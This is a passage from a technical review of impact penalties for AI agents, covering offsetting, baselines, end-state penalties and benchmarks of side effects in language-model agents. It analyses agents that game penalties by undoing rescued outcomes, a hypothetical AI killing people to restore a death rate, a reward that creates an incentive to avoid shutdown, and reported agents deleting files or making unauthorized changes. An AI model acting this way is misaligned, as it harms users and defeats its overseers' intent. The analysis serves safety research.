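If βδ is below 1, the agent gains from every step the vase spends off the belt, so it never puts the vase back. If βdelta is above 1, each of those steps is a loss, and the agent doesn't move the vase in the first place. Returning the vase is therefore never the best choice, whereas with the one-off reward it was the best choice at every weight that allowed a rescue.

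This depends on δ staying constant. If the deviation measure counts gains, a rescued vase differs little from the baseline while the baseline vase is still on the belt, and much more once that vase has broken. On a longer belt, the deviation might be 0.05 for the first 10 steps after the rescue and 0.5 for the remaining 9. With β = 4, the agent gains 0.8 points on each of the early steps and loses 1 point on each of the late ones, so keeping the vase safe earns 8 − 9 = −1. If the agent can put the vase back just in time for it to break together with the baseline vase, it earns about 8. The incentive to offset therefore returns for any β between 2 and 20.

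It would not happen on the layout of the Vase environment described earlier, where the vase in the baseline breaks on step 4 and the agent cannot get the rescued vase to break before step 9. Returning the vase therefore earns at most 5(1 − βδ), where δ is the deviation after step 4, and this is positive only when leaving the vase alone earns more. No similar delay prevents it in a task where the agent can reverse its work quickly, just before the deviation jumps, as in the example of the parcel whose depot locks its doors at a known time.

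A designer can guard against such jumps by increasing the reward. A reward of r points per step prevents offsetting if r is greater than β times the largest deviation that the task effects will cause. The designer has to know this deviation in advance or overestimate it.

### Benefits that the reward leaves out

Krakovna defended this use of the task reward by arguing that the impact penalty is meant to cover what an agent should not do. Keeping the vase safe is something the agent should do, so it belongs in the task reward. The reward already has to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette. Here it has to keep outweighing the penalty after the task is done.

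Lindner and colleagues argue that in all but simple tasks, designers cannot assign a reward to every consequence. A designer usually rewards a state that signals completion, such as the vase being off the belt, although the reason for the task is often a consequence of that state, such as the vase staying intact. Any consequence left out brings the agent no reward but still adds to its penalty.

In her own example, Krakovna suggested rewarding either states in which the vase is intact or states in which it is off the belt. The choice hardly matters in the grid world, because a vase on the floor cannot break. In a real room, an agent rewarded for keeping the vase off the belt could smash it on the floor and still collect its point at every step, and the vase would then match the broken one in the baseline.

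The cancer cure has this problem on a larger scale. Suppose an AI earns r points for each year in which nobody has cancer, and the fall in deaths adds δ to the deviation. If the AI lets the death rate fall, it earns r − βδ a year. If it kills enough people to restore the old rate, it avoids the penalty and still earns the full r. Raising r increases both totals equally, so no value of r removes the incentive to kill.

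The designer could add a reward for a low death rate. This would protect those lives, but the other consequences of the cure, such as a larger population and lower hospital incomes, would each need a reward too. The list of rewards would have to be as complete as Yudkowsky's whitelist. Rewards are also riskier than a whitelist, which only removes the penalty for an effect. A reward for a low death rate would give the AI a reason to lower the rate further, for instance by keeping people at home.

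### Objections to paying after completion

Lindner and colleagues raised three more specific objections. One is that the rewarded states can themselves have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore those effects.

Suppose β is 10 and the finished task adds 0.5 to the deviation, for a penalty of 5 points per step. To prevent offsetting, the state-based reward must be more than 5 points per step. Suppose also that a short cut would finish the task 5 steps sooner but break a lamp, which adds 0.1 to the deviation for the remaining 20 steps, for a total penalty of 20 points. With a reward of 6, finishing sooner gains the agent only 1 point for each of the 5 steps, so it spares the lamp. If the reward is 10, it gains 5 points per step, or 25 in total, and breaks the lamp. Any reward between 5 and 9 prevents offsetting and spares the lamp,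 but a designer who doesn't know the deviations and chooses a high reward to be sure of preventing offsetting will cause the agent to break it.

The proposal also assumes a state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues point out that many tasks have no such state, and that the agent instead collects rewards at various times during an episode. For example, if a robot delivers thirty parcels a day, its designer would have to keep rewarding it for each parcel as long as the parcel stays delivered, and decide when to stop, since customers open their parcels and throw the boxes away.

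Their remaining objection is that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes the task has a reason to avoid being switched off. At β = 5 in the table above, each step after the rescue is worth half a point, so an agent switched off ten steps early loses 5 points. An agent with a one-off reward would lose nothing, and under the inaction baseline it would even escape the remaining penalties. The objection depends on the assumption that the reward stops when the agent is switched off. Reinforcement learning normally works that way, but a designer who trains an agent in simulation could keep counting the points for the safe vase after shutdown.

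None of the three shows that a state-based reward fails for a simple task with a clear end, such as the vase task. The omitted consequences are the more serious problem, because choosing better numbers does not help with them. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline that would allow clean-up while preventing harmful offsetting.

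### Restarting the baseline when a reward arrives

Krakovna had also suggested a change to the baseline, for cases in which a designer cannot write a suitable state-based reward. The agent uses the inaction baseline, but restarts it from the current state whenever it receives a task reward. If k is the time of the last reward, or 0 if there has been none, the baseline at time t is

s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵏ⁾

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since time k. It keeps changing after a restart, so the agent does not gain by stopping natural processes, whereas it would gain if the baseline were a fixed snapshot.

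In the Vase environment, the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points, and the baseline then restarts from that state. Putting the vase back now causes a deviation, whereas leaving it alone does not. The one-off reward caused the problem before, but it now marks when the task effect becomes part of the reference state.

The method needs sparse rewards, which arrive only when the agent has achieved something the designer wants to keep. Designers often make a task easier to learn by adding shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress, but each of these would restart the baseline too early. In the door example, an agent that receives a reward only at the store compares itself with a world where the door stayed shut, so it closes the door. If the designer adds a small reward for getting out of the house, the baseline restarts with the agent outside and the door open.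 The vase then breaks in the baseline as well, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

If the agent receives a reward at every step, the baseline resets at every step and becomes the stepwise inaction baseline. A designer therefore cannot combine this method with a state-based reward, which gives the agent a reward at every step while the task remains done.

A restart also makes every existing side effect part of the reference state. Suppose the agent breaks a lamp on step 1 on its way to the vase, and this adds 0.1 to the deviation. With β = 10, the ordinary inaction baseline would penalize the agent by 20 points over the 20 steps. If the baseline restarts after the reward on step 2, the agent loses only 2 points. Similarly, an agent that has spilled paint does better to finish its task first, which ends the penalty and leaves it no reason to clean the floor.

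Some damage appears only after the restart. Krakovna therefore wanted inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, so that the agent compares the predicted future of the current state with that of the old baseline. An agent that has left something about to fall is then penalized for the breakage when it collects its reward. It can avoid the penalty by securing the object beforehand, which the stepwise inaction baseline would not have encouraged. The rollouts described earlier average over future states instead of adding them up, so the agent would still lose only 2 points for the broken lamp unless the designer gave these rollouts extra weight.

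Rollouts also reintroduce the problem with Turner's device. If the deviation measure counts gains, the agent is penalized less at the restart for a rescue that will later reverse itself.

Inaction baselines are also difficult to use with standard learning methods, which assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action. An inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed, and a restarted one depends on where the last reward arrived. For the ordinary inaction baseline, Krakovna suggested comparing the agent's state with a random state from the path it would follow by doing nothing. Another option was to apply a single penalty at the start of the episode, based on comparing the predicted results of the agent's whole policy with those of inaction.

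### Judging only the end state

An agent can do its job well and still disturb the world temporarily, for example by opening a door, moving furniture or digging up a road. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proposed a penalty that does not count such disturbance. They proved that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment.

The agent still receives the penalty in instalments. As *Low impact agency* sets out the formula, d(sₜ) is the distance between a list of features of the current state and the same list for the baseline state. The penalty for moving from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is

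γd(sₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent pays for the new distance and gets back what it paid for the old one.

To find the total over an episode of T steps, multiply the instalment at time t by γᵗ, as with any later reward, and add them up:

Σₜ γᵗ[γd(sₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ)] = Σₜ [γᵗ⁺¹d(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗd(sₜ)]

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. For three steps, the right-hand side is

[γd(s₁) − d(s₀)] + [γ²d(s₂) − γd(s₁)] + [γ³d(s₃) − γ²d(s₂)]

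The terms in d(s₁) and d(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same is true of the terms for every intermediate state, however long the episode is, which leaves γᵀd(s_T) − d(s₀). The agent starts in the same state as the baseline, so d(s₀) = 0 and the total is γᵀd(s_T).

Suppose the agent spills paint on step 3, which adds 0.2 to the distance, and cleans it up on step 8. Under the end-state penalty, with β = 10 and no discounting, it loses 2 points for the spill and regains them when it cleans up. An ordinary penalty with the inaction baseline would subtract 2 points on each of five steps, 10 in total, and cleaning up would not restore them. If the agent never cleans up, it loses 36 points over a 20-step episode with the ordinary penalty but only 2 with the end-state penalty. A designer who switches to the end-state penalty therefore has to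 raise β to give lasting damage the same weight.

Discounting further reduces the penalty for late damage. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᵀ is about 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.37 after 100, so an agent that has done lasting harm would receive a smaller discounted penalty if the episode went on longer.

Griffin and colleagues described their penalties as scalable, general and compatible with model-free algorithms, which learn without predicting how the environment will respond. They also proved that, under certain conditions, an error in specifying the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, and they bounded the loss when the policy does change. In a range of grid worlds, the penalties prevented side effects while letting the agents complete their tasks.

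An agent can still complete the task and then undo its benefits. With the inaction baseline for the rescued vase, the distance can be set to 1 if the vase is intact at the end of the episode and 0 if it is broken. Without discounting, the agent earns 50 − β if it rescues the vase and leaves it alone, 50 if it reverses the rescue, and 0 if it does nothing. At every positive β, the agent therefore collects its 50 points and then returns the vase, which breaks. A penalty at every step at least stopped the agent from attempting the rescue once β was high enough, but here a temporary rescue incurs no penalty.

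A state-based reward does not combine well with an end-state penalty either. On the layout described earlier, an agent that receives 1 point for every step with the vase off the belt can wait until step 18 to put the vase back. It breaks on step 20, just in time for the final comparison. The agent gives up 3 points of reward and avoids a penalty of β:

| What the agent does | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 15 |
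|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back on step 18 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For most of the episode, the reward gives the agent a reason to protect the vase, but at the end the agent has only a few points of reward left to lose. Krakovna's proposal works because the agent incurs the penalty and receives the reward over the same period.

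The end-state penalty works when everything the agent has changed should go back to normal. An agent that goes shopping has a reason to close the door if leaving it open would lead to a broken vase, which would count against it at the end. But in Turner's example of an agent juggling bombs, a dangerous plan incurs little or no penalty because it ends well. Applying the penalty in instalments helps a little, because an agent that people interrupt halfway has already been penalized for its current distance from the baseline. If the agent expects a 10% chance of being stopped before it can clean up, the expected penalty for making the mess is about a tenth of the full amount. That may be too little to deter it from a plan that would be disastrous if interrupted.

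### A window of a few steps

The compromise in *Low impact agency* is an inaction baseline that covers only a limited time. The agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps, rather than judging one action at a time, and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. Within those steps, it behaves like an agent with an ordinary inaction baseline. After τ steps, the baseline restarts from the current state of the world.

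Here the baseline restarts every τ steps, whereas in Krakovna's method it restarts when the agent receives a reward. This works without sparse rewards, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on when in the window a task falls. Suppose τ is 10, and the agent rescues the vase on step 2 of a window. As in the Vase environment, it can put the vase back on the belt, and the vase will be broken by step 9. The agent returns the vase because matching the baseline avoids the penalty for the last two steps. If it rescues an identical vase on step 8, the window ends before it can finish undoing the rescue, and the vase is safe.

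Danilo Naiff and Shashwat Goel, who wrote the review, worry more about long periods. An agent may have caused a large change before it had any impact penalty. Under a full inaction baseline, it would later try to reverse that change even if people had come to rely on it, as with the gap in the hedge. A short window limits this danger.

### Future tasks and the return to the inaction baseline

Another reason to penalize impact is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase cannot later put flowers in it. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) used this idea to replace the penalty with an extra reward for preserving the ability to do possible future tasks.

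Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and in the simplest version all states are equally likely goals. The agent imagines two copies of itself setting off for the goal, one from the current state and one, the reference agent, from the baseline state. The faster copy waits at the goal for the slower one. In a deterministic world, the value of the task is therefore

Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

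where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from the current state s to the goal, and Nᵢ(s′) is the number from the baseline state s′. If the reference agent cannot reach the goal at all, the task is worth nothing, and the agent gains nothing by keeping it possible.

The paper recommends the inaction baseline for this reward because of the door example. It also shows that in a deterministic world the reward creates the same incentives as a relative reachability penalty that counts only losses. That penalty had led the agent to return the vase when used with discounting and the inaction baseline, so the recommended method should have the same weakness.

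A calculation with two possible future tasks, one needing an intact vase and one needing a broken vase, confirms this. After the rescue, once the vase in the baseline has broken, the reference agent can no longer reach an intact vase, so that task is worth 0. The agent needs seven steps to reach a broken vase, so with γ = 0.99 the other task is worth 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. The average is 0.47, and it rises to 0.50 if the agent lets the vase break. Without a baseline, both tasks count in full, and the average is about 0.97 if the vase is intact and 0.50 if it is broken. The baseline therefore stops the agent from interfering with other people's affairs but also removes its reason to keep the vase.

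The paper's reward schedule falls between penalizing the agent at every step and penalizing it only at the end. The agent receives a share 1 − γ of the future-task reward at each ordinary step and the full amount at a terminal state, where the current task ends. After discounting, these weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99 and an episode that ends at step 20, about 82% of the weight falls on the final state. Reversing the rescue would then gain the agent roughly 0.03β over the whole episode. This gain is small, but nothing offsets it if the agent receives the task reward only once and moving doesn't reduce its reward.

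The experiments measured interference and side effects, not offsetting. Agents that computed the extra reward exactly, with the inaction baseline, caused neither in the sushi restaurant, the Box environment, a room with a vase in the way, or a puzzle in which the agent had to collect two coins without pushing boxes into corners. Without the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode. A version that estimated the extra reward with neural networks was less reliable, averaging 1.04 side effects per episode in a larger puzzle with three coins, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. The agent could not have put the coins back, because they disappear when collected. Krakovna and colleagues left undesirable incentives other than interference for later work.

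In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and Saxena (2022) also derived an objective based on future tasks. They assumed that the agent starts with an imperfect reward and learns its true objective later, and showed that the best policy trades off the imperfect reward against the ability to achieve a range of future tasks. They tested the idea in two grid worlds. This suggests another reason not to break a rescued vase to match a baseline, since the agent may later learn that people want the vase.

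### Letting the prediction include the clean-up

Another way to encourage clean-up is to change the inaction rollout. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent misjudges any plan that takes several actions if the rollout assumes it never acts again. When considering a jump, for example, it cannot take its own landing into account. They suggest predicting what the agent would do under its current policy instead.

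In the red-light example, this would let the car leave its parking place without a penalty for the pedestrian, as long as its policy was to stop at the light. With the earlier figures, a policy of stopping earns 49 points and one of driving through earns 50 − β, so the car should plan to stop whenever β is above 1.

As before, once the car is moving, driving on causes no further deviation, while stopping loses a point for the delay. A car that reconsiders at the light will therefore drive through it, so the change helps only if the agent commits to a whole policy at the start. Many learning methods choose the best action separately in each state, and an agent trained that way would not be bound by the plan used to calculate its first penalty.

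### Sorting effects by cause

Lindner and colleagues proposed using a causal graph to put information about the task into the baseline. In this graph, an arrow from one event to another means that the first influences the second. The designer marks the goal state, and any event that arrows lead to from that state counts as a consequence of the task. The agent may not interfere with these consequences, but it may offset anything else.

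This rule gives the right answer in both standard examples. The vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so its safety is a consequence of the goal and the agent must leave it alone. The open door is a step towards reaching the store rather than a result of reaching it, so the agent may close it. The rule also improves on an exemption for everything that follows from the completed task. If an AI paints cars pink with self-replicating machines that eat bystanders, the deaths happen whether or not the cars are pink. They result from the method rather than the goal, so the AI may prevent them.

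Whether the agent is allowed to offset an effect can depend on how the designer describes the goal. Suppose an agent builds a nuclear power plant that releases radiation. If the goal is a running plant, the radiation is a consequence of the goal, and the agent isn't allowed to offset it. If the goal is electricity for a town, the radiation is a consequence of the method, and the agent can add safety features. The second description is closer to what people want, but the designer has to know to choose it. Even a well-chosen goal has some consequences that people would like the agent to soften, such as the income hospitals lose after a cancer cure.

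The method also needs a causal graph of everything the agent might affect. Lindner and colleagues restricted the proposal to tasks with a goal state and left open how to extend it to tasks with rewards spread over time.

The law also needs to sort the results of an action. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, argues that AI researchers use the term "side effect" too loosely, and that calling a harm a side effect implicitly reduces the responsibility for it. He starts from medicine, where a side effect is a reaction other than the intended one. His procedure first identifies the outcomes a policy is intended to bring about, then everything necessary for those outcomes to occur. Anything else the policy causes is a side effect. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna likewise defined a side effect as an impact that is not necessary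 for achieving the objective.

Ashton counts the necessary steps as intended because a person who intends a result must also intend the only means to it. Breaking eggs, for example, is an intended part of making an omelette. This is sensible when assigning blame, but it would be a poor rule for deciding what an agent may undo, because a necessary change is not always one that should last. The agent had to open the door to reach the store, so on Ashton's definition the open door is not a side effect, yet people still want the agent to close it. Lindner and colleagues' rule handles the door better because it protects only what follows from the goal.

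### Side effects that people would want to keep

Some side effects are welcome, so even perfectly separating task effects from side effects would not determine what the agent should undo. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no extra cost while doing something else. People would want the agent to keep capturing it, but an impact penalty discourages this. With an inaction baseline and a measure that counts gains, the agent might even have an incentive to release the gas again.

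Their example of a chemical plant shows the opposite error. An AI runs the plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste, compared with a plant that is not operating. Some of the reactions it can choose produce harmless oxygen, and others produce toxic waste. The penalty favours whichever reaction produces less waste, even if most of it is poisonous. Increasing the penalty's weight eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, and reducing it does not change the AI's choice of reaction. The designer could give each kind of waste its own value, but that requires the judgments about good and bad that impact penalties were supposed to avoid.

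Several proposals would have the agent ask people for those judgments. Lindner and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an agent asks an overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions it can. They also suggest that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the impact score is high, particularly if the task reward and the penalty conflict. An agent that has rescued a vase would ideally ask before putting it back, so the score would have to flag that action even though it brings the world closer to the inaction baseline.

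Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on people's ratings of how much impact an action has. They expect people to agree about impact more often than about values, since both supporters and opponents of an invasion would call it a large change. Agreement about size would not be enough to prevent harmful offsetting, because saving a vase and breaking it are changes of similar size. Raters would also have to say which changes they wanted to last. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent might learn to manipulate such a model and exploit its errors, and they call for studies of how often this would happen.

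## 2019 to 2026: tests in larger environments and in software agents

Agents put a rescued vase back on the belt in tiny grid worlds that researchers had built to expose that behaviour. Since 2019, researchers have also measured side effects in much larger simulations and in language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate software. They designed these tests mostly to detect damage, so the results provide much less evidence about offsetting.

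### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test for side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. In some levels it has to create cells on blue goal squares, and in others remove red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

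Wainwright and Eckersley score an agent's side effects against an inaction baseline, which they get by running the level for the same number of steps without the agent. Because random events can make two runs differ, they continue both versions for another 1,000 steps and compare the average density of green cells at each position. The score is the smallest total change that would turn one arrangement into the other, and a perfectly safe agent scores 0. Moving a cell n squares counts as tanh(n/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, while adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

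They used this score only for testing. The penalty in training had a starting-state baseline, which the agent could compute without simulating the level. The agent lost λ points (the penalty weight) whenever a cell changed from its starting value, and got them back if it reset the cell. Goals were exempt. The table shows some of the results, with each figure as a fraction of the maximum possible in the level:

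| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Remove cells, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
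| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without spawners, the penalty reduced damage but also made agents complete less of the task. With spawners, the penalty caused interference. Every new yellow cell counted as a change from the starting state, so agents destroyed the yellow patterns, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant took the dish off the belt. In levels where the agent only had to reach an exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

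Wainwright and Eckersley warned that an inaction baseline might encourage agents to offset their positive actions. Their own design was unlikely to produce offsetting, however, because an agent earns 3 points for each new cell on a goal square and loses them if the cell disappears. Goals are exempt from the penalty, so emptying the square would lose the agent 3 points without reducing the penalty.

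SafeLife could become a test of offsetting if its rules made the 3 points a one-off reward and extended the penalty to goal squares. With λ = 1 and no discounting, an agent that filled a square and left it alone would then earn 2 points. If it later emptied the square, it would recover the penalty and finish with 3. The test would also have to record which goals an agent had filled and later emptied, because the completion figure alone can't distinguish work the agent reversed from work it never did.

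### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained SafeLife agents with the attainable utility penalty. Their 2019 grid worlds had dozens of states, whereas SafeLife has billions, so they used a single auxiliary reward function because learning to pursue many random ones would have taken too long. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which then served as the auxiliary reward.

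The penalty compared each action with a noop, as in the stepwise inaction baseline. In levels with spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. In three tasks without spawners, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the unpenalized agent's side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty caused less damage in two of those three tasks, but usually earned no reward when there were spawners.

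Turner and colleagues note that the attainable utility penalty let the agent move crates and put them back later, with little penalty for the reversible disturbance. This allows clean-up but is not evidence that the penalty encouraged it. The experiment kept SafeLife's rule that an agent loses the reward for a goal if it undoes that goal. The experiment had no agent with an inaction baseline, so it did not repeat the 2019 comparison that isolated offsetting.

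### Comparing software before and after a task

Language-model agents can send emails, edit databases and delete files. A simple test is whether the requested result exists at the end. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) points out that an agent can pass this test after creating a duplicate or changing an unrelated record, so it audits the changes its agents made. In tasks that only asked for information, one type of agent made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 runs and another in 2 of 466.

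AppWorld, which Trivedi, Khot and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simulated world of apps and people. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), AppWorld's tests examine the final state and also look for unexpected changes (collateral damage). *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that such benchmarks compare states rather than steps because different sequences of actions can correctly fulfil the same request.

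Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, applied the idea to copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. They save the database tables before and after each task and compute

added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

where T is the set of records and the backslash means "without". A record that keeps its identifier but has different contents counts as modified. Each task has a list of required changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If any other change appears, the agent fails the task.

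Nine models attempted 224 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest pass rate, at 76%, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 29%. Pass rates don't measure how often side effects occurred, because an agent could also fail by not finishing the task.

In impact-penalty terms, this is a starting-state baseline with a comparison at the end and an exemption for listed changes. The baseline is safe in a sealed copy of an office, where only the agent changes anything. In a real office, a colleague might add a customer record while the agent was working. The comparison would count that record against the agent, so an agent trained on the score would have a reason to delete it.

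### An invoice and a temporary file

Suppose an agent has to send a customer an invoice. It saves a draft in a temporary file, sends the invoice and then deletes the file. The designer wants the agent to delete the file and to leave the invoice sent.

The required list has one entry, which is exactly one new sent invoice with the right customer and amount. The table compares this with a plain end-state penalty that has no list and adds 1 for every record or file that differs from the start:

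| What the agent leaves behind | Penalty without a list | Result with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice in the records, no temporary file | 1 | Pass |
| Invoice in the records, temporary file still there | 2 | Fail |
| Two copies of the invoice in the records, no temporary file | 2 | Fail |
| No invoice in the records, no temporary file | 0 | Fail |

Without the list, the agent minimizes its penalty by deleting the invoice from the records, which is harmful offsetting. With the list, the agent no longer has this incentive but still has a reason to delete the file. The stepwise inaction baseline would discourage deleting the file, because creating the file, sending the invoice and deleting the file would each add 1 to the penalty, for a total of 3, while leaving the file behind would keep the total at 2.

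If an agent sends a customer an invoice and then deletes the record, the customer still has the invoice, so removing the traces of an effect does not undo it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that restores an agent's files to an earlier state, and notes that the restoration does not undo network requests or calls to external services. Checking only the sender's database would therefore miss part of what happened.

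The list works because a person put information about the task into it. Like Yudkowsky's whitelist for the cancer cure, it has to be complete, which is much easier for an invoice. But a real accounting system might respond to the invoice by scheduling a payment reminder. If the designer forgot to list the reminder, the test would fail an agent that left it alone and pass one that cancelled it.

The copies of office services in *Agent-Diff* are unlikely to show this problem because they leave out internal effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues considered irrelevant to the evaluation.

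An incomplete list only makes the score wrong in a test, but in training it would give the agent an incentive. *ClawsBench* (2026), another benchmark that compares databases before and after a task, includes safety penalties in its scores and suggests that developers could use such scores as a reward signal for learning. If the list omitted the reminder, an agent trained on the score would have a reason to cancel real reminders. This is a prediction from the scoring rule, not an observed result.

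### A record deleted and restored

A final comparison also misses any change that the agent reverses before the task ends. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's record by mistake while preparing the invoice, then restores it with the same identifier and contents. The tables before and after differ only by the expected invoice, so the agent passes. But another program may have checked the database while the record was missing and cancelled the customer's order. If the agent instead restores the record with a new identifier, the comparison shows one deletion and one addition, and the agent fails even if the customer never noticed a difference.

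SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, checks every successful change an agent makes to emails, calendars and support tickets. It counts any of these changes that the user did not authorize as collateral damage, with a few exceptions for bookkeeping. Under this rule, both deleting the record and restoring it would count.

Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included collateral damage. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, with GPT-5.4 at 7.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 13.4%. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

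More than half of the runs with collateral damage involved ambiguous requests. For example, a user asked an agent to forward an email when two emails matched the description, and the agent forwarded one without asking. Excluding the ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage.

Checking every change has the opposite weakness from a final comparison, because a run with an unauthorized change counts as a violation even if the agent repairs it. For the invoice, a designer could combine the two methods. The list of permitted actions would let the agent create and delete its own temporary file, and a final comparison would check that the file was gone and the invoice was still there. Deleting and restoring the record would still count as a violation.

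Both kinds of check can miss some effects. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes between sending a request, the change it makes on a remote system, and the result the user wanted. If the connection fails just after the remote system has sent an invoice, the agent may see an error and repeat the request, which sends a second invoice. A test that checks only the agent's final answer would miss the duplicate.

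Deciding which changes to permit still requires judgment. Three people who had not written SABench reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with SABench's rule on 72 of those, but they could not agree on some others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also tried a policy of asking for confirmation, similar to the feedback that Lindner and colleagues recommended. The policy cut collateral damage by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share of goals they achieved fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

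*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways a task might go wrong, such as an agent adding an unrequested item to a shopping cart. The paper therefore uses a separate review of the whole sequence of actions to find side effects, and weighs each one by how serious it is. This shifts part of the work from writing a complete list beforehand to judging the changes afterwards.

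### How often agents clean up

Agents often fail to plan to undo changes that a user needs only temporarily. In one test in *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asks an agent to reduce motion on the screen while they edit a video, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. Agents turned the setting on but did not arrange to turn it off. Across ten models, agents made no plan to reverse the change in 64% of requests that implied a temporary need.

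The same paper notes that leaving the setting on would be correct if the user had only asked for less motion. A baseline cannot be used to distinguish these two cases, just as it cannot be used to distinguish opening the door to go shopping from opening it to air the house. A language-model agent at least has access to the wording of the request, which shows which case applies.

Agents do better when they can see and reverse their changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) introduces a file system that saves snapshots, so an agent can compare its files with earlier versions. Agents corrected their own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. This shows that agents can clean up after themselves when they have suitable tools, but it does not by itself show that an impact penalty is necessary.

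An agent also has to avoid undoing someone else's work. *GPT-5.5* (2026), an outside analysis of OpenAI's model of that name, reports scores for "perfect reversion", meaning that the model reversed its own changes without destroying the user's. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.52 with the newer model. If the score is the share of successful runs, that model still failed almost half the time.

Clean-up is especially useful after a failure. *LegacyWorld* (2026) tests agents on older office software and classifies unsuccessful runs partly by whether they leave lasting side effects. Suppose an agent creates a customer account but cannot create the invoice. The user may want the agent to remove the account, but keeping it would be right if the invoice had gone out. A penalty would have to depend on whether the task succeeded in order to reward the right choice.

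The repair can itself cause harm, as with the agent that ruined a floor while scrubbing off paint. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asks people to judge whether an agent fixed the original problem and whether it caused new ones, such as downtime or legal risk. A test that rewarded only the restored state could miss those new problems.

### Agents that undo finished work

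Coding agents sometimes reverse a correct solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug, then restored the old code to see how it behaved. The comparison revealed an unrelated bug. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash found the solution to a different problem, removed it in a later edit and never recovered it.

In the second run, the agent may have lost a correct solution simply because it misjudged its own work. The final code alone could look like the result of harmful offsetting, but there is no evidence that the agent gained anything by returning to the earlier state. The deliberate test is easier to explain because the agent restored the old code to learn from it.

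Agents can also destroy things by mistake. After reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the model had most often tried to redefine the location of the home directory so that it could use a temporary one, then deleted the real one by mistake (quoted in Willison 2026). This may have been a failed attempt at clean-up, but Sottiaux's explanation does not involve a penalty. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 also reports that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates remained low.

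### Agents trained to avoid side effects

Developers train language-model agents to avoid damage, but the published methods differ from the penalties that caused offsetting in grid worlds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

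The reward discourages the agent from reverting the user's edits, which would be interference. It does not measure how far the agent's own work has moved the world from a baseline, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a finished task or cleaning up its own side effects. OpenAI would have to encourage that cleanup in another way.

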